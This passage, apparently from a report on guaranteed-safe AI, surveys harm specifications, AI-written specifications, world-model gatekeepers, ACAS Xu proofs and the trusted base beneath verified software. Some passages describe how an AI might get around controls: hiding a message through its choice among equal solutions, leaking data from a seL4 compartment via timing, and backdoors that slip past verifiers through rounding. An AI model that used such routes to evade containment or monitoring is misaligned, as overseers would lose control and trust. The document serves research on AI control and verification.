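In the hardest case that Beckers and colleagues consider, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. It would hit that car in 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Beckers and colleagues give this outcome a value of 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the stationary car and 1 for no injury.

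If the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing, both options harm Bob, and the specification "never cause harm" permits neither. Beckers and colleagues therefore define *strict* harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. Steering into the fence is then permissible. But Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have avoided both collisions. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, steering into the fence was strict harm. Whether the car meets a specification against strict harm can therefore depend on which alternatives the specification's author listed.

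Richens, Beard and Thompson object in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that this definition counts too many actions as harmful, because it compares an action with every alternative and keeps the worst result. A surgeon who saves a patient but leaves a scar would count as harming the patient if some other operation would have left none. They prefer to compare an action with one default action, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues reply with a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Under the rival definition this is not harm, because the doctor took the default action, even though the drug left the patient worse off.

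Neither side has a definition that works without someone judging what is normal. Halpern co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, which calls his definition an appealing starting point but says that using it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Honesty is also hard to define. A rule that an AI may say only true things would forbid honest mistakes and permit a misleading selection of facts. A rule that it may say only what it believes comes closer to honesty, but enforcing it would require reliably extracting a model's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult.

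When engineers cannot define a term precisely, they can sometimes write a rule that does not use it. They cannot define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, for example, but they can specify that a car must not collide with anything. They can also specify that a DNA synthesiser must refuse a list of known pathogens. These rules can be checked because they are narrower, but the synthesiser would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

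### When AI writes the specification

Few people who ask an AI for software will write a formal specification, so the AI has to translate their request into one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong, using a request for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user could want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops any number that occurs twice. Either reading leads to a precise specification and a program that provably meets it. Lahiri argues that only the user can say which is right, and that checking specifications is therefore the central bottleneck.

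*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of mistake. In its example, a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0.

| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | The list may not contain repeats | A program that finds the wrong 20 can pass |
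| Too many inputs | The list need not be sorted | A correct binary search fails |
| Too many outputs | Any position that holds a 20 will do | A program that finds the wrong 20 can pass |
| Too few outputs | −1 is not allowed | No program can pass |

Allowing too few inputs or too many outputs is more dangerous, because a faulty program can then receive a certificate. The opposite mistakes usually come to light when the proof of a correct program fails. (Agarwal and colleagues call a specification that accepts wrong outputs "unsound", while Lahiri calls it "incomplete".)

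Agarwal and colleagues had six models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They checked the specifications against known right and wrong answers, and against inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, other frontier models on 51–58%, and open-source models on 21–26%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve in code. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

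These results date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. But the scores fell steadily as the researchers added more tests, so even 77.8% may be too high.

Mathematical statements show the same problem. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of an AI's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Its main example is a theorem about a continuous function f on a compact set K, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. If K isn't empty, it contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

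One faulty translation leaves out the condition that K isn't empty, which makes the statement false. The mistake shows up when nobody can prove it. Another swaps the order of the quantifiers, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, because x can be y. A proof checker would accept the proof, although the statement is no longer about a maximum. *Lean Atlas* (2026) cites similar mistakes in attempts to formalise the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

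People make such mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 human-written specifications. The audit found faults in 80 of them, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In 48 cases the fault came from expressing the idea in Lean, most often from writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest item" becomes "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest item", which no program can satisfy for an empty list. Agents still proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the faulty specifications, depending on the system.

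The three systems in the audit wrote acceptable specifications of their own for 87% to 99% of the tasks. The agents themselves judged what was acceptable, although the researchers inspected the best system's work. Low scores also call for caution. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examined 469 recorded failures on another benchmark, VERINA, and found that 357 involved errors in the testing software.

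### What each remedy catches

People are best placed to notice when a specification describes the wrong task, but they easily miss errors in formulas. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a function that returns the items two lists have in common. It required that every item in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. An automated check found the error. The specification should have said that an item is in the result *if and only if* it appears in both lists.

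Reviewers do better with concrete examples. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. A user who rejects [2, 2] as the common items of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] has decided how to handle duplicates without reading a formula. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Translating the formula back into ordinary language is less reliable. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this can hide an error. That could happen if the translator adds a condition missing from the formula without pointing it out.

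Testing a specification means giving it answers already known to be right or wrong. If it rejects a right answer, it is too strict, and if it accepts a wrong one, it is too weak. These tests can be run before the program is written, but they catch only the mistakes that the examples reveal. Random testing in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 specifications, fewer than a quarter as many as the later audit did.

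Mutation produces many wrong answers by deliberately altering correct outputs or the program itself. If a specification still accepts an altered version, it has missed the change. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. An AI's specification required only that a lower-case letter become *some* capital, so it would have allowed "b" to become "Q". The verifier still proved the correct method against this specification. Checking the specification against 33 altered versions of the method produces a score, but *Spec-Harness* points out that the score doesn't show what to repair.

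Mutation can also raise false alarms when a task has several right answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) notes that an altered output may also be valid, as when a routine that sorts by surname swaps two Smiths. More seriously, mutation shows only whether the specification closely describes the program. If an AI misunderstood the request to remove duplicates, its program and specification could share the misunderstanding, and the specification could still catch every alteration.

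Comparing several independently written specifications can reveal such a misunderstanding. A solver looks for a case that one specification accepts and another rejects, and the user decides which is right. The comparison catches slips that only one author made and ambiguity in the request. For 13 of CLEVER's tasks, the benchmark's specification was sound but no AI-written one matched it, because the task description had more than one defensible reading. The comparison misses errors that all the specifications share, and shared errors are likely if the same model wrote them all.

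Agreement between two specifications can even be meaningless. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy each. Any two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore pass, however different they are, and Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They suggest also requiring a program that provably meets each specification.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

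A specification for an AI system in the physical world often has to include a tolerated probability of failure. A proof can show that the system's probability of failure stays below that limit, but not that the limit is right. Dalrymple and colleagues point to societal risk curves, which give the number of accidents of each size that society will accept per year.

A curve gives more information than an average. A system that kills one person every year and a system that kills a thousand people once every thousand years both average one death a year, but a society that tolerates isolated accidents may refuse to risk a disaster. The curve still doesn't show who bears the risk, and people may judge an accident differently if it kills bystanders rather than the system's users.

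Someone also has to convert the limit into a specification. If society accepts one fatal accident a year and the system acts a billion times a year, the probability of a fatal accident per action must be at most one in a billion. If the company later doubles the number of actions, the same certificate allows two fatal accidents a year.

Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do. The AI misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would probably have achieved, and concludes that the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital argues that using the AI was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison. No calculation can settle this dispute, because the two sides may agree on every fact and still choose different defaults,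 the outcomes against which they measure harm.

Without the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues call for, the company that writes the specification also chooses the standard for judging its own product.

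## World models: guarantees about effects outside the computer

Even with an exact definition of harm, it may be impossible to tell whether a system will cause harm by examining the system alone. If a warehouse robot issues the command "move the arm 30 centimetres to the left", the command is harmless if the space is empty and dangerous if somebody is standing there, and the robot's software doesn't determine which is the case. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore distinguish specifications that relate inputs to outputs, which a verifier can check from the program, from specifications that relate inputs to outcomes. Checking a claim about outcomes also requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

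The model doesn't have to describe everything. It has to predict the results of an action in enough detail to determine whether the specification holds. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, as they do verifiers, this time from 0 to 5. For a car's emergency brake, the levels might look like this:

| Level | World model | Example for an emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | A network learns to brake from recorded drives |
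| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A second network predicts where the car will stop |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models people wrote | AI proposes braking equations, and engineers check that it takes the standard ones seriously |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Engineers have checked every equation |
| 4 | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics | A proof connects the equations to the physics of tyre and road |
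| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | The brake command never exceeds the hardware's limit |

A level 5 property holds whatever the world is like, but it may guarantee little. In the example, a car can stay within the hardware's limit and still hit a wall. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

Some existing safeguards work at level 1. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict the consequences of a computer-using agent's actions, so that the safeguard can stop harm that would appear only several steps later. These predictions may be useful, but their error rate has no proven bound.

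### How a gatekeeper decides

The gatekeeper in Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA would put a world model between a powerful AI and the world. In outline, it works like this:

1. The AI proposes an action or a plan.
2. A verifier uses the world model to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a bad outcome.
3. If that limit is no higher than the risk the specification allows, the action goes ahead.
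4. Otherwise a simpler controller, with its own proof of safety, takes over.

Nobody has to trust the AI that made the proposal, but the calculation in step 2 is only as good as the world model it uses. The result depends heavily on how that model handles what people don't know.

Sometimes people know the odds. Weather records may show how often a road freezes in January, and the model can include that probability. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Bayesian uncertainty. In other cases nobody can justify any particular probability, for example that drivers will start to cut in front of a new kind of car. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. A model can represent it as a set M of possible descriptions of the world, and the gatekeeper then needs a guarantee that holds for all of them:

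> Allow action a only if, for every model m in M, the probability of harm is at most ε.

Here ε is the risk that the specification allows. Suppose ε is 1% and an action is dangerous only on ice. One forecast gives a 0.1% chance of ice and another gives 1.5%, and nobody knows which to trust. The rule above uses 1.5% and blocks the action. Averaging the forecasts would give 0.8% and allow the action, but that assumes each forecast is equally likely to be right.

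The same method can deal with people. The model can list everything a pedestrian could do, rather than predict what the pedestrian will do, and the verifier checks each possibility. This is called conservative over-approximation because the model includes everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that can't. If nothing in the larger set leads to harm, nothing the pedestrian can really do will either. The straight lines that verifiers draw above a ReLU are also over-approximations, and both can raise false alarms. For example, if the model allows any pedestrian to leap in front of the car at any moment, no moving car can be verified as safe.

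### A braking guarantee that fails on ice

Suppose a car travels at v metres per second, takes half a second to react to an obstacle, and then brakes as hard as the road permits. If μ is the friction between tyre and road, the stopping distance in metres is

> d = v/2 + v² / (19.6 μ)

where 19.6 is twice the acceleration due to gravity. The specification requires the car to stop before an obstacle 60 metres ahead. The engineers assume, for this illustration, that μ always lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Because the car stops sooner when friction is higher, they only have to check the lowest value. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the distance is then 10 + 40.8 = 50.8 metres, which proves the property for the whole range.

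| Speed (m/s) | Friction μ | Stopping distance | Stops within 60 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 33 m | Yes |
| 20 | 0.5 | 51 m | Yes |
| 20 | 0.1 (ice) | 214 m | No |
| 10 | 0.1 (ice) | 56 m | Yes |

On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car would still be moving at about 63 km/h when it reached the obstacle. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't apply here because the ice's friction is outside the range it covers.

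The engineers could extend the range down to 0.1, but the highest speed they could then prove safe is about 37 km/h, and the car could not exceed that speed even on dry roads. A gatekeeper that received the probability of ice as an input could allow 72 km/h on nights when that probability is certainly below the limit, and hold the car to 36 km/h on other nights.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and one step per second, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 seconds but only 37% after 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Guarantees for short periods are therefore much easier to defend. But someone still has to estimate ε from observation,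 and an error rate measured on last summer's roads would be a poor estimate of the rate in January.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique of guaranteed safe AI that models of this kind will not be good enough for the threats that matter most. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, has replied. They disagree more about how much a model has to contain than about logic.

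Dickson's first premise is that proofs follow from complete rules, and that no complete rules exist for biology or society. He points out that even self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash, though lives and a great deal of money are at stake. For biology, he cites a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, that covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

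Ammann replies that a model needs to cover only what the specification mentions, at whatever level of detail is sufficient. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, and three imaginary springs imitated it well enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the springs' error. The robot is therefore good evidence that a simple model can be useful, but not that one can be safe to rely on when a mistake could cause serious harm.

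Her reply refutes the claim that a guarantee requires a simulation of everything. But for each application, somebody has to show that whatever the model leaves out doesn't matter. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because its builders then have to convince him that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. For a braking system the two activities are largely the same, since engineers would choose the friction range by listing the ways to lose grip, but they differ where nobody can list the dangers.

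Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate enough models of the world must be possible, because an AI that could seriously threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a gatekeeper has to predict the consequences of every plan it approves. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own understanding of the world.

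Dickson's next premise is that even perfect laws predict nothing without starting data, which is hard to collect from living things. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, since the laws of physics don't determine whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. Ammann answers that a guarantee can use limits instead of exact values. A proof that a machine stays below 50 degrees doesn't require its exact temperature, just as the braking proof needed only a lower limit on friction. This works when small errors in the starting data lead to small errors in the result, but not when they grow quickly, and Ammann herself excludes systems dominated by chaos.

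Dickson also argues that a proof about a design doesn't automatically apply to a physical object. Someone who buys a machine with a certificate can't easily tell whether its circuits match the ones in the proof, and the user of an online chatbot can't see which system is answering. He expects such guarantees to require continual physical inspection. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but agrees that the hardware then has to be protected from tampering. The need for physical safeguards is a permanent burden of using proofs, but it doesn't make them worthless.

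Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI will help with modelling. Dickson did not expect AI to transform it until AI far surpassed human experts, whereas Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for gaps in them while people audit the result. Both expected AI to be useful for finding proofs, and Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries support that. Those proofs provide little evidence about modelling, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof within seconds, while finding out that a model of a cell is wrong may take an experiment.

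### DNA screening

One test of the dispute is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that machines that make DNA to order should work only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does, and recently discovered RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles and whose function is unknown.

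Ammann suggests the narrower question of whether a virus could enter a human cell at all. A verifier would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model how each pair interacts within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann accepts that the test is beyond current abilities.

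This model is conservative about infection but not about harm in general. Dickson had already pointed out that a sequence can be dangerous in other ways, such as by being inserted directly into a person's cells. A screen that checked only for viral entry could approve such a sequence with a valid proof.

Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark had something simpler in mind. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. That is feasible because the proof involves no biology and only has to show that the machine checks each order against the list and that nobody can bypass the check. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers who need one that isn't on the list would have to wait for its approval.

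*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that an AI can release a dangerous laboratory protocol without any robot carrying it out. Controls on equipment, even perfect ones, therefore can't replace controls on information.

### Systems that influence people

Dickson's objections are most persuasive for AI whose effects depend on what people do next. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, a developer would need to know whether the reader will post it online, put it in a speech or forget it, and whose beliefs it might change. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

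Over-approximation doesn't give a useful guarantee about how people react to text. A car can keep a safe distance from every place a pedestrian could reach, because physics limits how far a person can move in a second. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what a person might do after reading a paragraph. If the model allows every conceivable reaction, it includes some reader who does harm after almost any answer, so the gatekeeper has to block nearly everything. If it allows only plausible reactions, the guarantee depends on an unproven theory of psychology.

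Ammann largely concedes this. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It can still work where individual differences average out, as in the electricity demand of a large city. She recommends starting with areas that scientists already understand well, such as power grids and supply chains.

She also suggests a way to use an AI that might manipulate anyone who talks to it. The AI may return only a solution with two proofs, one that the solution is correct and one that no other solution exists. It can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Without the proof of uniqueness, the AI could send a hidden message by choosing between two equally good timetables, for example. The method suits some planning problems but not requests for advice, which have no unique correct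 reply.

### Do the aircraft collide?

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid one another, show what a world model adds where the physics is simple. The ten properties that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition still cover only single pieces of advice, not the loop in which an aircraft turns and the system advises it again. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that this loop prevents collisions from every starting position.

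Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the system prevents collisions. Their world model assumed favorable conditions: the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft obeys every instruction immediately. They counted it as a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

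The method works backwards:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, so that it can receive only a limited number of different inputs.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small groups, about 1.27 million in the first attempt.
3. For each group, find every situation one second earlier in which the network's advice would have led there.
4. Repeat until no earlier situation exists, which rules out that group, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins. In that case the system can steer from a normal start into a collision.

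The search usually found a collision in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the cases on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft collided again. In one case, the system's aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

In another case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind, and the number for its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. A proof of local robustness around either value would not have covered the jump.

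Bak and Tran then narrowed the conditions. With the system's own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded version safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. At one fixed pair of speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second, the proof took only a minute. As with friction, a guarantee for one range of speeds did not apply outside it. At 964 feet per second, just below the range in the first proof, they found a collision with the original networks.

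Random simulation would probably have missed the collision at 964 feet per second. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft gradually lost vertical separation, as they did in that case. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so at least nine in ten found none. In those collisions, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second.

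The collisions are stronger evidence than the proofs, because the idealised model leaves out some real behaviour. Real intruders sometimes fly straight, so a collision with one that does is a genuine fault. But real intruders also turn, sensors make errors and pilots react late, and the proof covers none of this. It also rules out collisions only at one-second intervals, and it applies only to the networks with rounding. An operator who wanted the guarantee would have to install the rounding and fly only at the speeds the proof covers.

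Researchers have proved more about simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two open-source designs, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, inspired by early versions of the real systems. Bak and Tran report that an earlier proof for HorizontalCAS allowed for sensor errors and pilot delay, but assumed that both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and took 227 hours of processor time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which looks for ways to certify such networks, still uses similar designs as test cases.

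### A gate for a mobile network

Mobile networks are a convenient place to test a gatekeeper because their failures are less severe. *OpenTwin* (2026) describes a program that saves energy by switching off radio cells that nobody is using. Before each action, a gate checks a digital twin, a running simulation of the network, and approves the action only if the estimated risk of breaking the rules is within a set limit.

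Without the gate, the program saved 11.1% of the energy but sometimes broke the rules. With the gate at its loosest setting, it saved 6.12%, and the gate blocked every action it should have. But the gate also blocked many safe actions, letting through only 47% of them at a risk budget of 30%.

The amount of data also limits the guarantee. The gate sets its threshold from n recorded periods of normal operation and can't certify a risk smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 99 periods, the smallest risk it can certify is 1%, and certifying a risk of one in a million would take almost a million periods. For risks below the limit, the operators have measured failure rates but no guarantee. A risk budget of 1% may be acceptable for a phone network, but the method would need far more data for anything that could kill people.

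ARIA hoped to test gatekeepers in similar settings, and its original call for applications, described in ARIA's *Funded projects*, included telecommunications networks. On the power grid, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex safeguarded AI agents for grid edge flexibility* aims to coordinate devices with many learning agents, a method that operators have been reluctant to adopt without safety guarantees. But the current programme plan by Ammann reports no results from physical applications, so it provides no evidence for either side of the dispute about modelling the world.

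### Checking the model while the system runs

The guarantee in Dalrymple's plan depends on a world model, so the plan includes a run-time monitor to check whether observations still fit that model. This answers critics who ask why anyone with a guarantee would need a monitor.

In the braking example, a friction of at least 0.5 means that the car should slow by at least 4.9 metres per second during each second of full braking. If it slows by only 1 metre per second, the proof does not cover that road. But the monitor can detect this only when the car brakes, because a car cruising at constant speed needs little grip and behaves much the same on ice as on a dry road. If the car is doing 72 km/h on that road and first brakes 60 metres from an obstacle, the monitor will correctly raise an alarm, but too late for the car to stop before hitting it.

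The backup controller has to take over while it can still bring the system to safety. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier checks only whether the backup could still do this a couple of steps from now. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. This is much easier than proving that the advanced controller is always safe, because the proof has to look only a short way ahead. But the proof still relies on the same world model. If the model wrongly assumes that the road is dry, it may predict that the backup can stop in time when it can't.

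A monitor also can't check quantities that nobody measures. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that barrier functions, which keep a laboratory robot within safe limits, can't cover hazards missing from the model and don't replace checks for problems such as contamination. The monitor would find nothing wrong if the robot followed its predicted path exactly while spreading a contaminated sample.

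A world model may also have matched past observations because the system has not yet been where the model is wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse mostly from the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe and fast, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Every observation so far fits the model, so a monitor would not raise an alarm.

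Delgrange proposes that the verifier should track how much data supports each part of the model and treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough. One way is to keep every model that fits the data and accept a new plan only if it is an improvement under all of them. Some of those models would include forklifts in the shortcut, so the robot would stay in the corridor. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to complex settings. Delgrange presents the combination as a research agenda, and it would protect the robot only from dangers that at least one of the models can represent.

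## What a proof itself depends on

A certificate for a warehouse robot depends on a model of the warehouse. A certificate for a sorting routine needs no world model, but it still relies on things that nobody has proved. These make up its trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the certificate to mean what it says. If somebody proves a sorting routine correct in Lean, compiles it and runs it on a laptop, the trusted base has at least six layers:

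| Layer | What has to be right | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The formal statement matches what people meant | An empty list counts as sorted output |
| Axioms | The basic rules of the logic don't contradict one another | Every statement has a proof, including false ones |
| Checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a proof that 0 = 1 |
| Compiler | The machine code does the same as the source code | A comparison gives the wrong answer |
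| Runtime | The supporting code handles memory and files correctly | It reserves too little memory for the list |
| Hardware | The chip behaves as its formal model predicts | A cosmic ray changes a stored number |

Developers can replace some of this trust with further proofs. Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, describes a demonstration whose proofs extended down to the processor's design, so users did not have to trust the compiler, the runtime or that design. They still had to trust the tools that turn the design into a circuit, the external memory and the formal requirements. Kumar considers this feasible for complex systems with good specifications, but very far from typical software development.

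### seL4's published assumptions

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the developers of the seL4 kernel, lists what the kernel's proofs take for granted. The unproved parts include about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, all of which the developers have reviewed by hand. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as specified and that nobody has tampered with it.

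The list of assumptions has changed over time. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so a compiler bug can no longer undermine the proof on those processors.

The seL4 proof still assumes that devices that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly. This matters for containing AI because graphics processors, which run most large AI models, can access memory this way. A team that used seL4 to contain a model would therefore have to verify the graphics processor's driver too.

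Timing leaks also fall outside the guarantee. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when the first mistake comes later in the password. An attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 208 guesses, 26 for each letter, instead of up to 209 billion.

seL4's developers have proved that the kernel doesn't leak secrets through the data it stores, but this proof doesn't cover timing. Two programs that the kernel keeps apart might still communicate if one varies how heavily it uses a shared part of the processor and the other measures the delays. An AI agent could send data out of its compartment in this way without contradicting the theorem.

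### Bugs at the edges of verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in three verified research prototypes. Each ran on several computers and had to keep its data consistent even if some of them crashed. The researchers read the code, duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and simulated system errors. They found 16 bugs:

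| System | Interface code | Specification | Verification tools | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interface code connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, this code regularly saved a snapshot of the data but destroyed the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. The protocol was proved correct on the assumption that saved data would not be lost.

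One of the bugs counted as interface faults was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified part. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, this code ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

The worst fault in the verification tools made IronFleet's build program report every program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. The solver crashed because IronFleet came with incompatible libraries, and the build program read the verifier's first message but ignored a second one reporting the crash. The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs did not cause the fault.

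Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which are notoriously hard to implement. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The comparison is loose, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users, but it suggests that the proofs prevented protocol bugs. The researchers then built a toolkit that mainly tests the interfaces, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

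Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

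CompCert, the verified compiler, was among the 11. Six of its mistranslations came from an unverified part that prepares the source code. In one, the compiled program denied that −1 is at most 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for an offset between −32,768 and 32,767, but CompCert gave it −44,432 because the model omitted the limit. (The next program in the chain caught the error.)

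Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence that the verified code is correct, but both studies also show why the unverified code around it needs testing.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

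Proofs about neural networks have an additional gap, because they usually assume exact arithmetic while chips round. Consider a calculation that a network could contain:

> f(x) = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

The function f(x) = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 equals x in exact arithmetic, so a verifier can prove that f(x) is at least 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1. But the ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers used in neural networks have only 24 significant binary digits and cannot represent 16,777,217. For x = 1, the chip rounds the sum to 16,777,216, and the subtraction then gives 0, which violates the property. If the software subtracts the two large numbers first, it returns 1. Different chips and software libraries may perform the operations in different orders.

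Real networks rarely contain anything so lopsided. With 32-bit numbers, rounding normally changes the result of one operation by at most about one part in 17 million, so it matters mainly when two scores are nearly tied. Large language models often use shorter numbers to save memory, and in one common 16-bit format, a single operation can be off by up to one part in 256.

An attacker can look for inputs for which a network's top scores are nearly tied. Researchers have found images that a network misclassified when run, even though a verifier had proved the network robust around them. They have also built networks with backdoors that a verifier missed because of rounding in the verifier's calculations.

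A verifier can guard against its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding this strictly on ordinary processors, according to its developers, but they don't make the same claim for graphics processors. A guarantee about the deployed network must also allow for that network's own rounding. One way is to prove that the right answer's score leads the others by more than rounding could change that lead. If rounding can shift the scores by at most 0.001 in total, a proven lead of 0.01 is enough.

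Rounding also makes it harder to judge which verifier is right when two disagree. The competition's organisers accept an input as a full counterexample only if it lies exactly within the permitted set and violates the property when they run the network in a fixed software environment. Suppose the property is that the output stays above zero, and a tool submits an input for which it calculated −0.00003. If the organisers' run gives 0.00002, the tool still gets full points because the result is within 0.0001 of a violation. But the input doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof, so both tools can earn points for contradictory answers.

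Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Earlier competitions also allowed inputs slightly outside the permitted set, which could make a true property count as false. The fixed environment makes the verdicts reproducible, but its arithmetic also involves rounding, so a borderline verdict could change with different software.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

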